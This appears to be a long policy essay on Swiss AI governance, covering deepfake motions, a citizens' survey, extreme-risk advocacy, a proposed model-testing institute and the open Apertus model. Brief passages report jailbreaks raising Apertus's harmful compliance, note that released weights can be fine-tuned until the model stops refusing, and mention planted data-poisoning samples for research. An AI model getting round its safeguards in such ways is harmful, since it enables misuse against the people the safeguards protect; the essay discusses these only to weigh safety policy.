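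The Council of States has supported related demands. In March 2026 both chambers adopted a motion by Fabio Regazzi, a Centre member of the Council of States, for a strategy against the misuse of images. In June the Council of States voted 31 to 11 to require large platforms, search engines and AI providers to protect minors, according to cash's *Ständerat will Kinder- und Jugendschutz im Internet verstärken*. The Federal Council had advised against this and said it was already working on the matter in its platform bill. Jans has since backed two more motions on intimate deepfakes, by Yvonne Bürgin of the Centre and Céline Amaudruz of the SVP, according to Blick's *Jans nimmt Sex-Deepfakes ins Visier*. Bürgin wants to extend criminal law to artificial intimate images, which no Swiss offence explicitly covers.

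Mahaim's second motion probably succeeded because it was narrower and because the Grok images had made the harm visible. A rejected applicant has no such image to show parliament and may not even know that she was discriminated against. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether a majority would support an anti-discrimination act. But it does show that when the harm is clear, the National Council will accept instruments much stricter than a code of conduct, such as a duty to assess products before release and an oversight body that can punish foreign companies.

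### A survey and a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva surveyed residents of French-speaking Switzerland about AI in 2025 and then brought some of them together to make recommendations. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people completed the questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to spend four days in an assembly. The organisers chose 40 of them through a weighted random draw designed to balance age, sex, education level, canton and political views.

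In the survey, 57% of respondents highly trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities, 10% for technology companies and about 2% for social media companies. Strict public control of AI development was supported by 70% and opposed by 12%. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% named the Swiss government and only 6% named technology companies, though 27% did not know. Nine in ten wanted AI systems to always tell users that they are dealing with a machine.

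The 40 citizens met over two weekends in November 2025. They heard experts and two members of parliament, agreed on five issues and drafted 20 proposals, by the organisers' count. These include a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical practice, secure funding for research and for Apertus, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The citizens also wanted authors to be able to refuse to let AI use their work. Although they proposed stricter oversight, participants on average viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the beginning.

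The survey cannot show what Switzerland as a whole thinks, because it left out the German- and Italian-speaking regions, where most of the population lives. Within French-speaking Switzerland, nine out of ten people who received the letter did not reply. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put some of them off. People who distrust universities may also have been less willing to answer a university's questionnaire, which would inflate the figure of 57%. The gap between 70% and 12% on public control is too wide to be due to chance, but it could be narrower among people who did not reply. The assembly shows what a varied group of volunteers can agree on after they have had time to learn about the subject, but with only 40 members it cannot replace a poll.

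The results support the rights camp on oversight and transparency, but they offer less support on discrimination. Biased or unfair decisions worried 50% of respondents, the lowest share for any of the six problems in the survey. Malicious uses such as cyberattacks worried 81%, and AI that becomes too powerful or uncontrollable worried 63%. None of the assembly's proposals deals specifically with algorithmic discrimination.

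### Present harms and extreme risks

Some defenders of fundamental rights are wary of talk about extreme risks. Müller and Pannatier contrast frequent speculation about AI's future opportunities and challenges with AI's current effects on equal treatment and democracy. They are arguing about priorities, without claiming that extreme risks are impossible. The argument has some force in a country where few officials work on AI and parliament moves slowly. Courts can examine existing ranking systems, while the case for acting on loss of human control depends partly on forecasts.

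After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Müller and Spielkamp also criticised governments, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, for putting hope and money into ever larger models that enrich a few companies. They were criticising the promotion of AI, not research into its dangers. Still, a debate focused on the most powerful models can make their developers seem indispensable, including as advisers on regulation.

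People who prioritise extreme risks can reply that waiting for proof makes sense only if society can recover from the first case. A court can compensate the applicant but cannot undo an attack on hundreds of hospitals. They can also argue that rights against an employer or a hospital do not bind the foreign developer who decides whether to release a dangerous model.

In Switzerland the two camps have already worked together. AlgorithmWatch CH and the think tank Pour Demain signed Digitale Gesellschaft's *Zivilgesellschaftliche Grundsatzforderungen zur Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz und automatisierten Entscheidungssystemen* (2023). The signatories demanded protection from discrimination and effective supervision, as well as the precautionary principle and ultimate human control over automated decision systems.

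Mahaim's motion gives the two camps another common interest. An oversight body would need technical staff, access to the system and the power to penalise a foreign company, both to check whether an image generator can digitally undress people and to check whether a model can help someone break into a hospital network. The two camps could support the same authority and still disagree about which test it should run first.

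## The case for acting on extreme risks

People who put extreme risks first argue that such events could overwhelm the outside help societies normally rely on to recover from a failure. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances drive to the next hospital and technicians from elsewhere help to restore the system. This works because hospitals usually fail one at a time. If an attack shut down hundreds of them at once, along with the power companies that supply them, ambulances would have no working hospital to drive to. A biological weapon made with an AI model's help could be worse, since an outbreak may keep spreading long after the attack.

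Advocates conclude that the most important checks must come before a developer releases a model. Developers largely check their own models, as the Green National Council member Gerhard Andrey writes in his column for Inside IT. They have good reason to test carefully, because a disaster could ruin them, but they also face pressure from competitors and launch dates. When a company's safety report lists no dangerous abilities, outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly the company looked for them.

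Andrey also writes that AI systems now become more powerful within weeks and months, while the planned Swiss AI bill may not reach parliament before the end of 2028. Models can change a great deal between the first draft of a law and the day it takes effect. This concern does not depend on predicting whether or when a catastrophe will happen. It is a reason to base standards on what a model can do, so that they also cover models that do not exist yet.

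The damage would also cross borders. A country that hosts a frontier developer gets most of the jobs and taxes but would suffer only part of the harm from a pathogen or a wave of cyberattacks, so it has an incentive to regulate less than the rest of the world would like. Switzerland is exposed to the harm but has no say in whether a model is released. It therefore has more to gain from international standards than the United States does, though this also means it has little to offer the Americans in return.

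The weakest part of the case is the probability of such events, because there is little past experience to estimate it from. Cyberattacks are the easiest example to justify, since criminals already extort money from hospitals and a better tool would let them attack more hospitals. Loss of human control is harder to assess because it depends on how future systems behave.

### Pour Demain in Bern and Brussels

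The think tank Pour Demain is the main Swiss organisation that argues for action on these risks. The OECD's profile of David Marti describes it as a Swiss think tank and Marti as its AI programme manager. Weblaw's profile of him describes it as a European think tank and says he leads its AI policy work. Neither profile is dated, but "European" fits an organisation that now has staff in Brussels as well as in Switzerland.

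Its staff know the institutions they try to persuade. Marti, who has a background in physics and data science, previously worked at the Federal Office for the Environment. Jimmy Farrell, who co-leads the think tank's EU work, worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's internal market and consumer protection committee, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell*. He has also worked for a public affairs consultancy, where he dealt closely with industry on digital and financial technology policy.

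The EU is an obvious place for a Swiss organisation with these aims to work. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks that their models pose to society at large. Switzerland has no such duties and plans none. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published to help developers comply with the Act while other bodies write the technical standards. A think tank that improves one sentence of such a code can affect every large developer that sells in Europe. A Swiss code would affect far fewer companies, and they could ignore it because they have no such duties under Swiss law.

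According to his profile, Farrell writes recommendations on how the EU can ensure that companies develop and deploy general-purpose models responsibly. This shows what Pour Demain works on in Brussels, but not whether the Commission adopted any of its wording.

### From monitoring to critical infrastructure

Pour Demain began its Swiss work when few people in Bern were discussing extreme risks. A slide presentation on AI and the role of politics lists questions that members of parliament asked in March 2023 about products already in use. Andreas Meier of the Centre party asked about damage from false statements by chatbots. Niklaus Gugger of the Evangelical People's Party asked which laws allow the authorities to examine AI in health care, and how these laws deal with robustness, safety and cybersecurity.

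Pour Demain wanted the state to look further ahead, and in 2022 it worked on a proposal for monitoring AI with members of parliament and Reatch, an association that brings researchers and politicians together. David Marti also wrote an article with Luca Schaufelberger on Switzerland's need for more insight into artificial intelligence. A government that monitors AI would track what new systems can do and where critical services depend on them, so that it could identify problems before, for example, a hospital was attacked.

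This demand is modest. It forbids nothing and costs companies little, so even opponents of regulation could support it. It also produces the evidence any later rule would need. Its weakness is that an office can watch a danger grow without having the power to act.

The foreign-policy think tank foraus (2023) expected the monitoring of AI systems to become an important topic again in the next parliamentary term, especially in sectors essential to national security. It linked monitoring to the expertise the state would have to build. In 2026, the Federal Chancellery's list of responsibilities still included no office for testing frontier models.

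In 2023 Pour Demain published a study of AI in Switzerland's critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and hospitals. Tobias Häberli, David Marti, Nicolas Zahn and Patrick Stadler based it on interviews with experts from 38 organisations. Interviews are a sensible way to learn where operators use AI and what worries them, since companies rarely publish this. But interviews cannot show how often the systems fail, and operators may not know about weaknesses that no one has exploited yet.

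The choice of subject was politically clever. Swiss politicians can dismiss a warning about superhuman machines as someone else's problem more easily than they can dismiss a Swiss power company's dependence on software it cannot inspect. The two subjects are different, though. A grid operator using only a simple forecasting model can still suffer a serious failure, and most of what it should do about that, such as keeping a manual fallback, has nothing to do with frontier developers.

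### Access and influence

According to his OECD profile, David Marti belongs to the organisation's Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, cannot legislate for them, but governments often borrow its definitions and recommendations. A seat in an expert group lets a small think tank comment on such texts early. The profile lists Marti under "Business", although he works for a think tank, and carries a disclaimer that contributors' opinions are not necessarily those of the OECD.

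To prove that it influenced an official text, a think tank would need the draft from before its submission, the submission itself, and a later version that contains the change. Even then, other organisations may have asked for the same change. Pour Demain has documented access through its seat at the OECD and Farrell's earlier job in the European Parliament. Both make influence more likely, but neither shows that Pour Demain changed an official text.

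The overlap between Pour Demain's Swiss study and later government work is similarly weak evidence. In December 2025 the Federal Council published a report on AI and cybersecurity that discusses how energy and medical care depend on working IT. Pour Demain had covered related topics two years earlier, but the government wrote its report in response to a postulate (a parliamentary request for a report) from Andrey.

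### The cross-party motion of October 2026

Extreme risks reached the National Council's agenda on 2 October 2026, when members of all six parliamentary groups presented their demands for the Geneva AI Summit. The motion's official title on parliament's website, as reported by Watson, translates roughly as "Shaping international AI safety with a Swiss claim to leadership". Andrey calls it a multiple motion, in which several members file the same demand. This shows how broad the support is, although filing a motion does not commit the rest of a member's group to vote for it.

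The members want the government to do three things, which cash summarises:

- At the summit, the Federal Council should actively work towards internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. The standards should depend on what the models can do and what effects they have.
- It should support the further development of an international network that ensures shared safety standards as well as independent evaluation and verification.
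- It should strengthen Swiss initiatives for technical infrastructure.

The demand for independent evaluation would change the most, because without it companies would decide for themselves whether they comply with the standards. The demand on infrastructure is the vaguest. It could mean a test institute, computing time on the Alps supercomputer or money for Apertus, and the government could satisfy it with a programme it had planned anyway.

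The members also said that being a good host is not enough, and that Switzerland needs more resources and an explicit goal. They wanted verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Andrey added that AI cannot regulate itself. Isabelle Chappuis, a Centre member from Vaud, said that automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons are fundamentally changing warfare, as Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* also reported. Her argument may win over members who care mainly about defence. It could also make an agreement harder to reach, since states guard their military programmes more closely than their companies' commercial plans.

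In their reports on the motion, Watson, cash and Swissinfo name only members of parliament and mention no outside drafter. Pour Demain works on the summit and wants much the same things, but that is not enough to credit it with the motion. Other organisations, including the Simon Institute in Geneva, work on the same subject, and members can write a motion without any of them.

### What the Federal Council accepted

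On 19 November 2026 the Federal Council said it was willing to accept the motions. This is surprising at first, because Albert Rösti had said in July that he would regret it if the risks of AI were the main focus at the end of the summit. The government gave no reasons, so one has to infer them from what it accepted and refused.

The government can fulfil a duty to "work towards" minimum standards by proposing them, even if other states decline. Minimum standards for a handful of models are also compatible with Rösti's wish for minimal regulation, since they would not affect a Swiss company that uses AI to sort invoices. The Federal Council opposed Linda de Ventura's motion for a process towards a binding treaty on severe AI risks, so it seems willing to promote common standards but not to commit to making them binding.

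The government has its own reasons to want a substantial result. In a discussion paper on hosting the summit, BAKOM (2026), known in English as OFCOM, argued that the event could strengthen Geneva during the crisis of the international organisations. Rösti also wants concrete results and therefore plans to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI, as he explained in cash's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*. He and the motion's sponsors agree that a group photograph is not enough, but they disagree about whether the results should be about risks.

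The National Council decides next on the cross-party motions. Its agenda for the last day of the previous winter session had a table of motions whose sponsors agreed with the government, with a column for those that a member contests (Schweizer Parlament, 2025). If the cross-party motions pass uncontested in the winter session of 2026, the Council of States could deal with them in March 2027, three months before the summit. If a member contests them, the government could go to the Geneva summit without a formal instruction. It could still pursue the motions' aims, because it does not need parliament's order to make a proposal at a conference.

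### A test institute for AI models

Andrey wants the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC), an organisation in Zug that looks for security flaws in digital products, to become an independent examiner of AI models. He wants its findings on AI to carry the same weight abroad as those of the Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute that analyses nuclear, biological and chemical hazards.

There is a good argument for building on an existing institute. The Federal Council's report on cybersecurity notes that IT systems are so complex that their weaknesses are hard to detect in time. A body that searches for such weaknesses has some of the right skills, but testing a frontier model differs from testing a product. To find out whether a model can attack a hospital, testers have to build a realistic copy of a hospital network, give the model suitable tools and let it try many times, then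 repeat this for each new version. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires biologists and strict secrecy, so Spiez itself might be a better place for that work.

Andrey's column contains no staff numbers, budget or agreement with a developer. A serious test programme would need steady funding and have to recruit from the same small group of specialists that company laboratories in Zurich want to hire.

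Access to the models is a greater difficulty than money. The NTC could test a model that is already on the market through its public interface, but the safeguards would be on, so it would learn little about what a criminal could do after getting around them. To test a model without safeguards, or before its release, the NTC would need the developer's consent. The United Kingdom set up a public institute for this purpose in 2023, and it also relies on developers agreeing to give it early access. Developers may see less reason to agree for a country of nine million people. The NTC would not need consent to download and examine models whose weights are public.

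The comparison with Spiez fails in two ways. Spiez can analyse suspicious samples within a system based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges states to admit inspectors, but no treaty obliges a state to let inspectors examine an AI model. AI tests are also less conclusive. A chemist can establish what a sample contains, whereas a tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model has shown only that her attempts failed. The test could do harm if the public took such a result as proof that the model is safe.

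The institute could begin with work that doesn't require frontier developers to cooperate. It could test the AI agents that Swiss hospitals and power companies plan to use, running them on copies of those organizations' systems, and publish the results. It could also examine the strongest models with public weights. This work would be useful to Swiss operators and would give the institute a record to show when it asked for more access.

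Switzerland could share the work with other countries. Germany has recently founded a national AI security institute to identify security risks early, as Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026) reported in September. For example, one country's institute could test for cyberattacks and another's for biological risks, and they could check each other's results. The network in the cross-party motion could organise this. A Swiss institute with a recognised speciality would probably be welcome in it, but one that only repeated British or German tests would add little.

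### A country without frontier developers

The most common objection is that Switzerland has nothing to regulate. No Swiss company develops a frontier model, and Rösti sees the country as a neutral mediator that can "give good advice".

Switzerland can regulate how AI is used within its borders, even though it cannot stop an American company from releasing a model and its market is too small for a threat of exclusion to matter much. Similarly, a country that builds no airliners still decides which ones may land at its airports. Swiss authorities could require an independent test before an AI agent gets access to the controls of a power grid, and a developer that refused to support the test would lose the grid operator as a customer. The authorities could also require the operator to report serious incidents and to be able to run the grid without the agent.

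The comparison with aircraft has limits, because a model can be used against Swiss targets without Swiss permission. An attacker in another country can use it against a Swiss hospital that has never bought any AI. Swiss rules for operators help against such attacks only to the extent that they make networks harder to break into and quicker to restore. Even sceptics about frontier AI can support backups and rapid security updates, which are worth having anyway. These measures would reduce the damage from a cyberattack but would do nothing about a biological weapon.

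Only the developers and their home states can reduce the remaining risks, so here Switzerland depends on diplomacy. Andrey hopes that Geneva can become the place where countries negotiate rules for the greatest AI risks, as Basel is for banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is an encouraging example because most large banks operate under its standards, even though these have no legal force. The committee's members are the supervisors of the main financial centres, and they write the standards into their own rules at home. Switzerland hosts the committee and, as the home of large international banks, also has a stake in its work. A Geneva committee on AI would need American and Chinese authorities willing to apply its standards.

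This willingness was lacking in Washington in September 2026. Deutschlandfunk reported that Donald Trump again rejected calls for stronger regulation, spoke of a "conspiracy" and argued that the United States must keep its lead over China. A German government spokesperson favoured solutions within the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. Neither Switzerland nor China is a member. If the important decisions are made there, Switzerland will again have to follow rules it did not help write. That is a reason for it to use the summit while it is the host.

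A smaller agreement may be more realistic, in which states agree on how to test models and share the results before they agree on what to prohibit. It would not bind a reluctant developer, but it would make it harder for a company to claim that its model is safe when several institutes have found otherwise. It would also survive a change of policy in Washington better than a treaty that needs American ratification from the start.

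Standards that depend on a model's capabilities would not affect most Swiss developers, including those who build Apertus, as long as their models lack the dangerous abilities. Open models that acquired these abilities would be harder to control. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or add safeguards to it, but no one can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Andrey wants rules on extreme risks and also wants Apertus and Alps to be the Swiss contribution to a decentralised "AI CERN". Anyone who wants both will eventually have to specify how capable a model may be before its developers should stop publishing the weights.

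## The case for open, publicly built models

A hospital that rents an AI model from an American company cannot find out what data it was trained on, and the company can change the model from one week to the next. Supporters of public models want Swiss hospitals to have an alternative that outside researchers have examined and that runs on the hospital's own computers. They believe Switzerland does more for safety by building such a model than by writing rules for models that no one in the country has inspected. When ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, EPFL professor Martin Jaggi called it a blueprint for a "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive AI model" (Swisscom, 2025). "Sovereign" here means that users can run and change the model without a foreign supplier's permission.

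### Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative

Switzerland could build Apertus because it already had a very large computer, the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, run by ETH Zurich's Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Alps has 10,752 graphics processors and is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Training the larger version of Apertus took about six million processor hours on up to 4,096 processors at once, not counting failures and restarts. The developers estimate that repeating the run would take around 90 days and five gigawatt hours of electricity, roughly what a thousand Swiss households use in a year. The original run required 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, about two thirds of the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks.

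ETH Zurich and EPFL began the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, in late 2023. Free access to the Alps supercomputer is probably worth more to the model's developers than the Swiss National AI Institute's budget, which averages five million francs a year. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per processor-hour, the main training run alone would have cost twelve million dollars.

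Jaggi sits on the initiative's steering committee and leads the work on Apertus with fellow researchers Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. Swisscom, the telecoms company majority-owned by the federal government, is the strategic partner and gives its business customers access to the model. Apertus uses a significant share of the available public computing time. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people disagree about this allocation.

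### Training data and retroactive opt-outs

The first release came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, or weights. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text is in languages other than English.

Most of the training data comes from collections of web pages that others gathered between 2013 and 2024. A website owner can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Developers who respect these files usually apply the version in force when a program copied the page. So if a newspaper first blocked AI companies in 2024, its articles from 2015 stay in the older collections.

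The Apertus team applied website owners' newer wishes to the older copies of their pages. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. It then downloaded their robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025. If a file barred AI programs, the team deleted the blocked content from all the earlier years. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

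The method excludes a site's text only if the site's owner objects. If a site had no such file, the team treated its text as usable, and an author whose article appears on someone else's site has to rely on that site's owner to object. This gives publishers less protection than the prior consent that Petra Gössi's original motion demanded, but more than they get from developers who ignore objections or apply them only to new pages.

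Other filters replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, and removed the 5% of text that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages. The team also excluded material with restrictive licences from the examples it used for later fine-tuning. In an experiment with the smaller model, excluding this material reduced the score on a strictly graded version of MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 51% to 25%. Most other scores changed little and some rose. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept the loss as a trade-off.

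### How the training objective limits memorisation

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text and adjusting its weights to reduce its prediction error. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model may memorize it and later reproduce it, including any private or copyrighted content. To reduce this risk, the developers used the Goldfish objective, which leaves out about 2% of the tokens when calculating the error.

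Take a short text with ten tokens:

The | patient | left | the | hospital | on | the | third | of | May

Suppose the method skips "third". The word still serves as context when the model learns to predict "of", but the model's prediction after "on the" is never corrected. If someone later enters "The patient left the hospital on the", the model has to predict the next word from general patterns in the language. It may continue with "same day", and from there its text will probably diverge from the original.

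The quantity that training tries to minimise is

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for every other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. In ordinary training, every Gᵢ is 1.

The software must skip the same token each time the passage recurs, or the model would learn "third" from another copy. It therefore uses a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each token to determine whether to skip it.

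To test the method, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. When Apertus was given the beginning of a planted passage, its continuation resembled the original no more than it did for books that weren't planted. But the model reproduced 22 of the 10,672 planted passages largely word for word. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appear on the web in many slightly different layouts. A single extra line break changes the preceding 50 tokens and can move the gap.

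Shakespeare's works are out of copyright, but the same weakness could affect a news agency report that dozens of papers print with small changes. The method also doesn't prevent the model from rewording an article, which was one of Gössi's complaints about AI services.

### The Swiss AI Charter

After this first stage, a model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. The team next trained Apertus on about four million example exchanges, then trained it to make highly ranked answers more likely while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. To rank answers, the model wrote ten for each question and a second AI model scored them. The reward for any new answer was the share of those ten whose scores it equalled or beat.

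A ready-made scoring model judged the quality of answers to about 380,000 ordinary questions. The team wrote the Swiss AI Charter for about 73,000 others that touched on politics, morals or culture. Its eleven articles draw on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus and privacy. Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the system show no self-preservation or power-seeking.

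The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Among answers that took a side, an average of 97% favoured the principles. Few people object to accurate answers or to preventing harm, so the result is little help in deciding what a model should do when two of the charter's articles conflict. The survey also doesn't measure whether Apertus follows the charter.

Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, graded the answers against the charter. The Swiss values in Apertus therefore partly depend on how Qwen interpreted a two-page text, which may have distorted them. The charter, the grading instructions and the code are public, so a sceptic can repeat the grading with another judge.

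### Capability and safety results

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the larger Apertus model with others from 2024 and 2025. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, is also fully open, while Meta and Alibaba published only the weights of Llama and Qwen. All figures are percentages.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Knowledge of Switzerland | Harmful requests fulfilled (HarmBench, lower is better) |
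|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 30.8 | 67.2 | 31.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86.6 | 67.8 | 70.0 | 10.6 |

Apertus was strongest on multilingual tasks. It translated between German and all six written varieties of Romansh better than Llama did, and it led the fully open models on a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages. In English it fell behind OLMo 2, which has less than half as many parameters. The developers call Apertus the leading fully open model, which is defensible for multilingual use but not for mathematics.

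The safety results are mediocre. When testers asked directly for something harmful, Apertus complied in about 10% of cases. With jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the share rose to 36%. The developers deliberately did not train the model to resist jailbreaks and left this to whoever deploys it. On a separate test in twelve languages, Apertus did about as well in Bengali or Serbian as in English. Patients in Switzerland write in many languages, so safety training that worked only in English would protect few of them. The team also tried by hand to get dangerous help from the model, for instance with weapons, and found nothing it thought should delay the release.

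The Apertus report warns against using the model without extensive adaptation and further tests. A hospital that chose Apertus for its email agent would therefore take on work that a commercial supplier might otherwise do, including protecting the agent against prompt injection.

### Apertus 1.5 and its users

According to Jaggi, Apertus 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, improves on the first version and takes account of user feedback. It can process images and audio, and is better at reasoning and using software tools (CSCS, 2026). The team also introduced Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models for weaker hardware. The release announcement contains no safety results, although a model that can use tools can also do more damage with them. This makes tests for AI agents, which EPFL researchers also develop, more relevant to Apertus.

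By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer may download a model repeatedly without building anything. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project and over a hundred derived models, according to Swissinfo.

EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the canton of Ticino uses a version of the smaller Apertus model, adapted for translation by the local company Artificialy. The cantonal migration office benefits most, since it handles personal documents in many languages and cannot easily send them to a foreign service. In Basel, the news outlet Bajour runs Apertus on its own computers to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

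The Zurich agency Liip has not used Apertus for clients. It tested the model in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city, and found that version 1.5 follows instructions better and more often declines to answer when it lacks information. But too many statements still lacked support in the sources the tool supplied. Artificialy, which likes Apertus for translation, says it does worse than other models with public weights on tasks that require several independent steps. A hospital could sensibly use Apertus to translate a discharge letter today, but using it for the email agent would be much riskier.

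The Swiss AI Initiative has also become more cautious about its legal claims. In June 2026 it advertised Apertus on its website as built to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. By November the same passage referred more generally to responsible techniques for respecting opt-outs and preventing memorisation.

### From openness to safety

The first safety argument for Apertus is that outside researchers can study it in ways that would require the company's help with a closed model. Anyone can test a closed model by asking it questions, but only its developer can check its training data. With Apertus, a researcher can search the training data for a suspicious sentence, test saved versions from different stages of training to find out when the model learned it, and alter the weights to see what changes. The developers also planted a small number of manipulated examples in the data and published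 them. Researchers can use these to study data poisoning, in which an attacker puts text on the web to try to influence a future model.

In practice, few people can do all of this. Even a simple search of 15 trillion tokens takes a large computer, and repeating the training takes Alps or a similar supercomputer. CSCS now offers Swiss academics access to Apertus 1.5 through its own servers, which makes it easier to test the finished model but not to examine how it was made.

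Supporters also assume that people who can inspect a model will find its faults. The memorised Shakespeare passages are a good example, because the team could explain them only by comparing the planted text with other copies in the training data. But the developers were checking their own work, which a conscientious company could also do privately. Better evidence would be serious faults that outsiders found and the developers had missed. Such evidence may accumulate, because the project has set up a public page where users can report harmful or false answers. Even when the developers fix a fault, each user has to install the corrected version, and some never will.

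The last step in the argument is that a university does not have to launch a model before a competitor does or please shareholders. So it can publish a table in which its model looks bad, as the Apertus team did, and give up some performance to respect opt-outs. Respondents to the survey in French-speaking Switzerland trusted universities far more than technology companies to develop AI responsibly, so an honest public developer would also start with more public trust.

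But public projects also face pressures. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that a tight schedule kept them from properly working out one of the main training settings. They also give wide adoption as a reason not to put too much weight on safety, because a model that refuses too often is less useful. A company could make the same argument. Public ownership removes the profit motive, but a team that has used millions of hours on a public machine still needs people to use the result. An independent test before each release would help, as it would with a commercial developer.

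### Removing the safeguards

Developers cannot recall published weights, and someone who has them can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge. No audit can prevent this, and the developers will not notice if it happens on a private computer.

One reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, since users cannot extract what it never learned. The Apertus team gives this as a reason for filtering the data before training. But its toxicity filter looked for prejudice, violence and abuse, and was not designed to remove, for example, a scientific article that would help someone grow a pathogen. A filter for such texts would be a natural addition to later versions, though it might make the model less useful to medical researchers. Because the training recipe is published, outsiders could check what the filter had removed.

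Supporters can also point out that other developers have already released the weights of stronger models, so someone who wants help with a cyberattack has little reason to choose Apertus. This reply is convincing for the existing versions, but only because they are weaker than other open models, and the initiative wants each version to be more capable than the last. The reply would no longer apply if Switzerland published the strongest open model in some dangerous field.

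Apertus 2.0, which the roadmap schedules for 2027, would be a good occasion to settle this. Before training ends, the initiative could name the abilities that would stop it from publishing the weights and ask an outside institute to test for them. If the model had any of them, the initiative could still release the code and most of the data recipe, because few criminals could muster the millions of processor hours needed to retrain it. The model would no longer be fully open, and vetted researchers would have to study it on the Alps supercomputer. That seems acceptable, since the rule would probably not affect the next version.

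### What a weaker model can teach

Another objection is that Swiss safety researchers would learn little about extreme risks from Apertus. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates in Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared. A model that struggles with multi-step tasks is unlikely to break into a hospital network on its own, so researchers cannot use it to study how a model would do so or how to stop it. Schlag himself says that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

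This objection is right about dangerous abilities, but many faults don't depend on them. Weak and strong models alike memorise text and can pick up prejudices from their data. A researcher who wants to know how a fault arises may learn more from a mediocre model with complete records than from an excellent one she can use only through a web page. She would then need access from the developers of stronger models to check whether the finding holds for those too. Apertus can therefore complement, but not replace, a test institute for frontier models.

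The project also trains people, which may turn out to matter more for safety than the model itself. Its technical report lists about a hundred contributors and advisers, most of them at Swiss institutions, and some have dealt with the failures that occur when thousands of processors train one model for months. A government that wants to question a frontier developer about its methods needs advisers with this kind of experience. Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, says in PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar* that the aim is to build expertise in research, society and business as well as to stimulate innovation.

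### ICAIN and a "CERN for AI"

The Swiss foreign ministry, ETH Zurich and EPFL presented a related idea, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. It is meant to give researchers access to supercomputers, data and expertise for projects that benefit the public, especially in countries without supercomputers. Its supporters argue that a few companies and states will otherwise decide what AI is for, and that a country without computing power cannot check what those companies and states say about their models.

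People often compare such plans with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states jointly pay for machines that few of them could afford alone, and scientists from all over the world share the results. A "CERN for AI" would fund and share computing power and models in the same way. In the decentralised version that Gerhard Andrey supports, countries would link existing centres such as Alps instead of building a new one.

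The analogy with CERN is useful for costs but weaker for safety. A treaty commits governments to fund CERN, while ICAIN depends on partners who volunteer their machines. Unlike CERN, which has no commercial rival, a public AI laboratory would compete with companies for processors and staff. Criminals might also find uses for the weights of a capable model, whereas collider measurements are of little use to them. Before training anything powerful, states would therefore have to agree on common rules for what a joint laboratory publishes.

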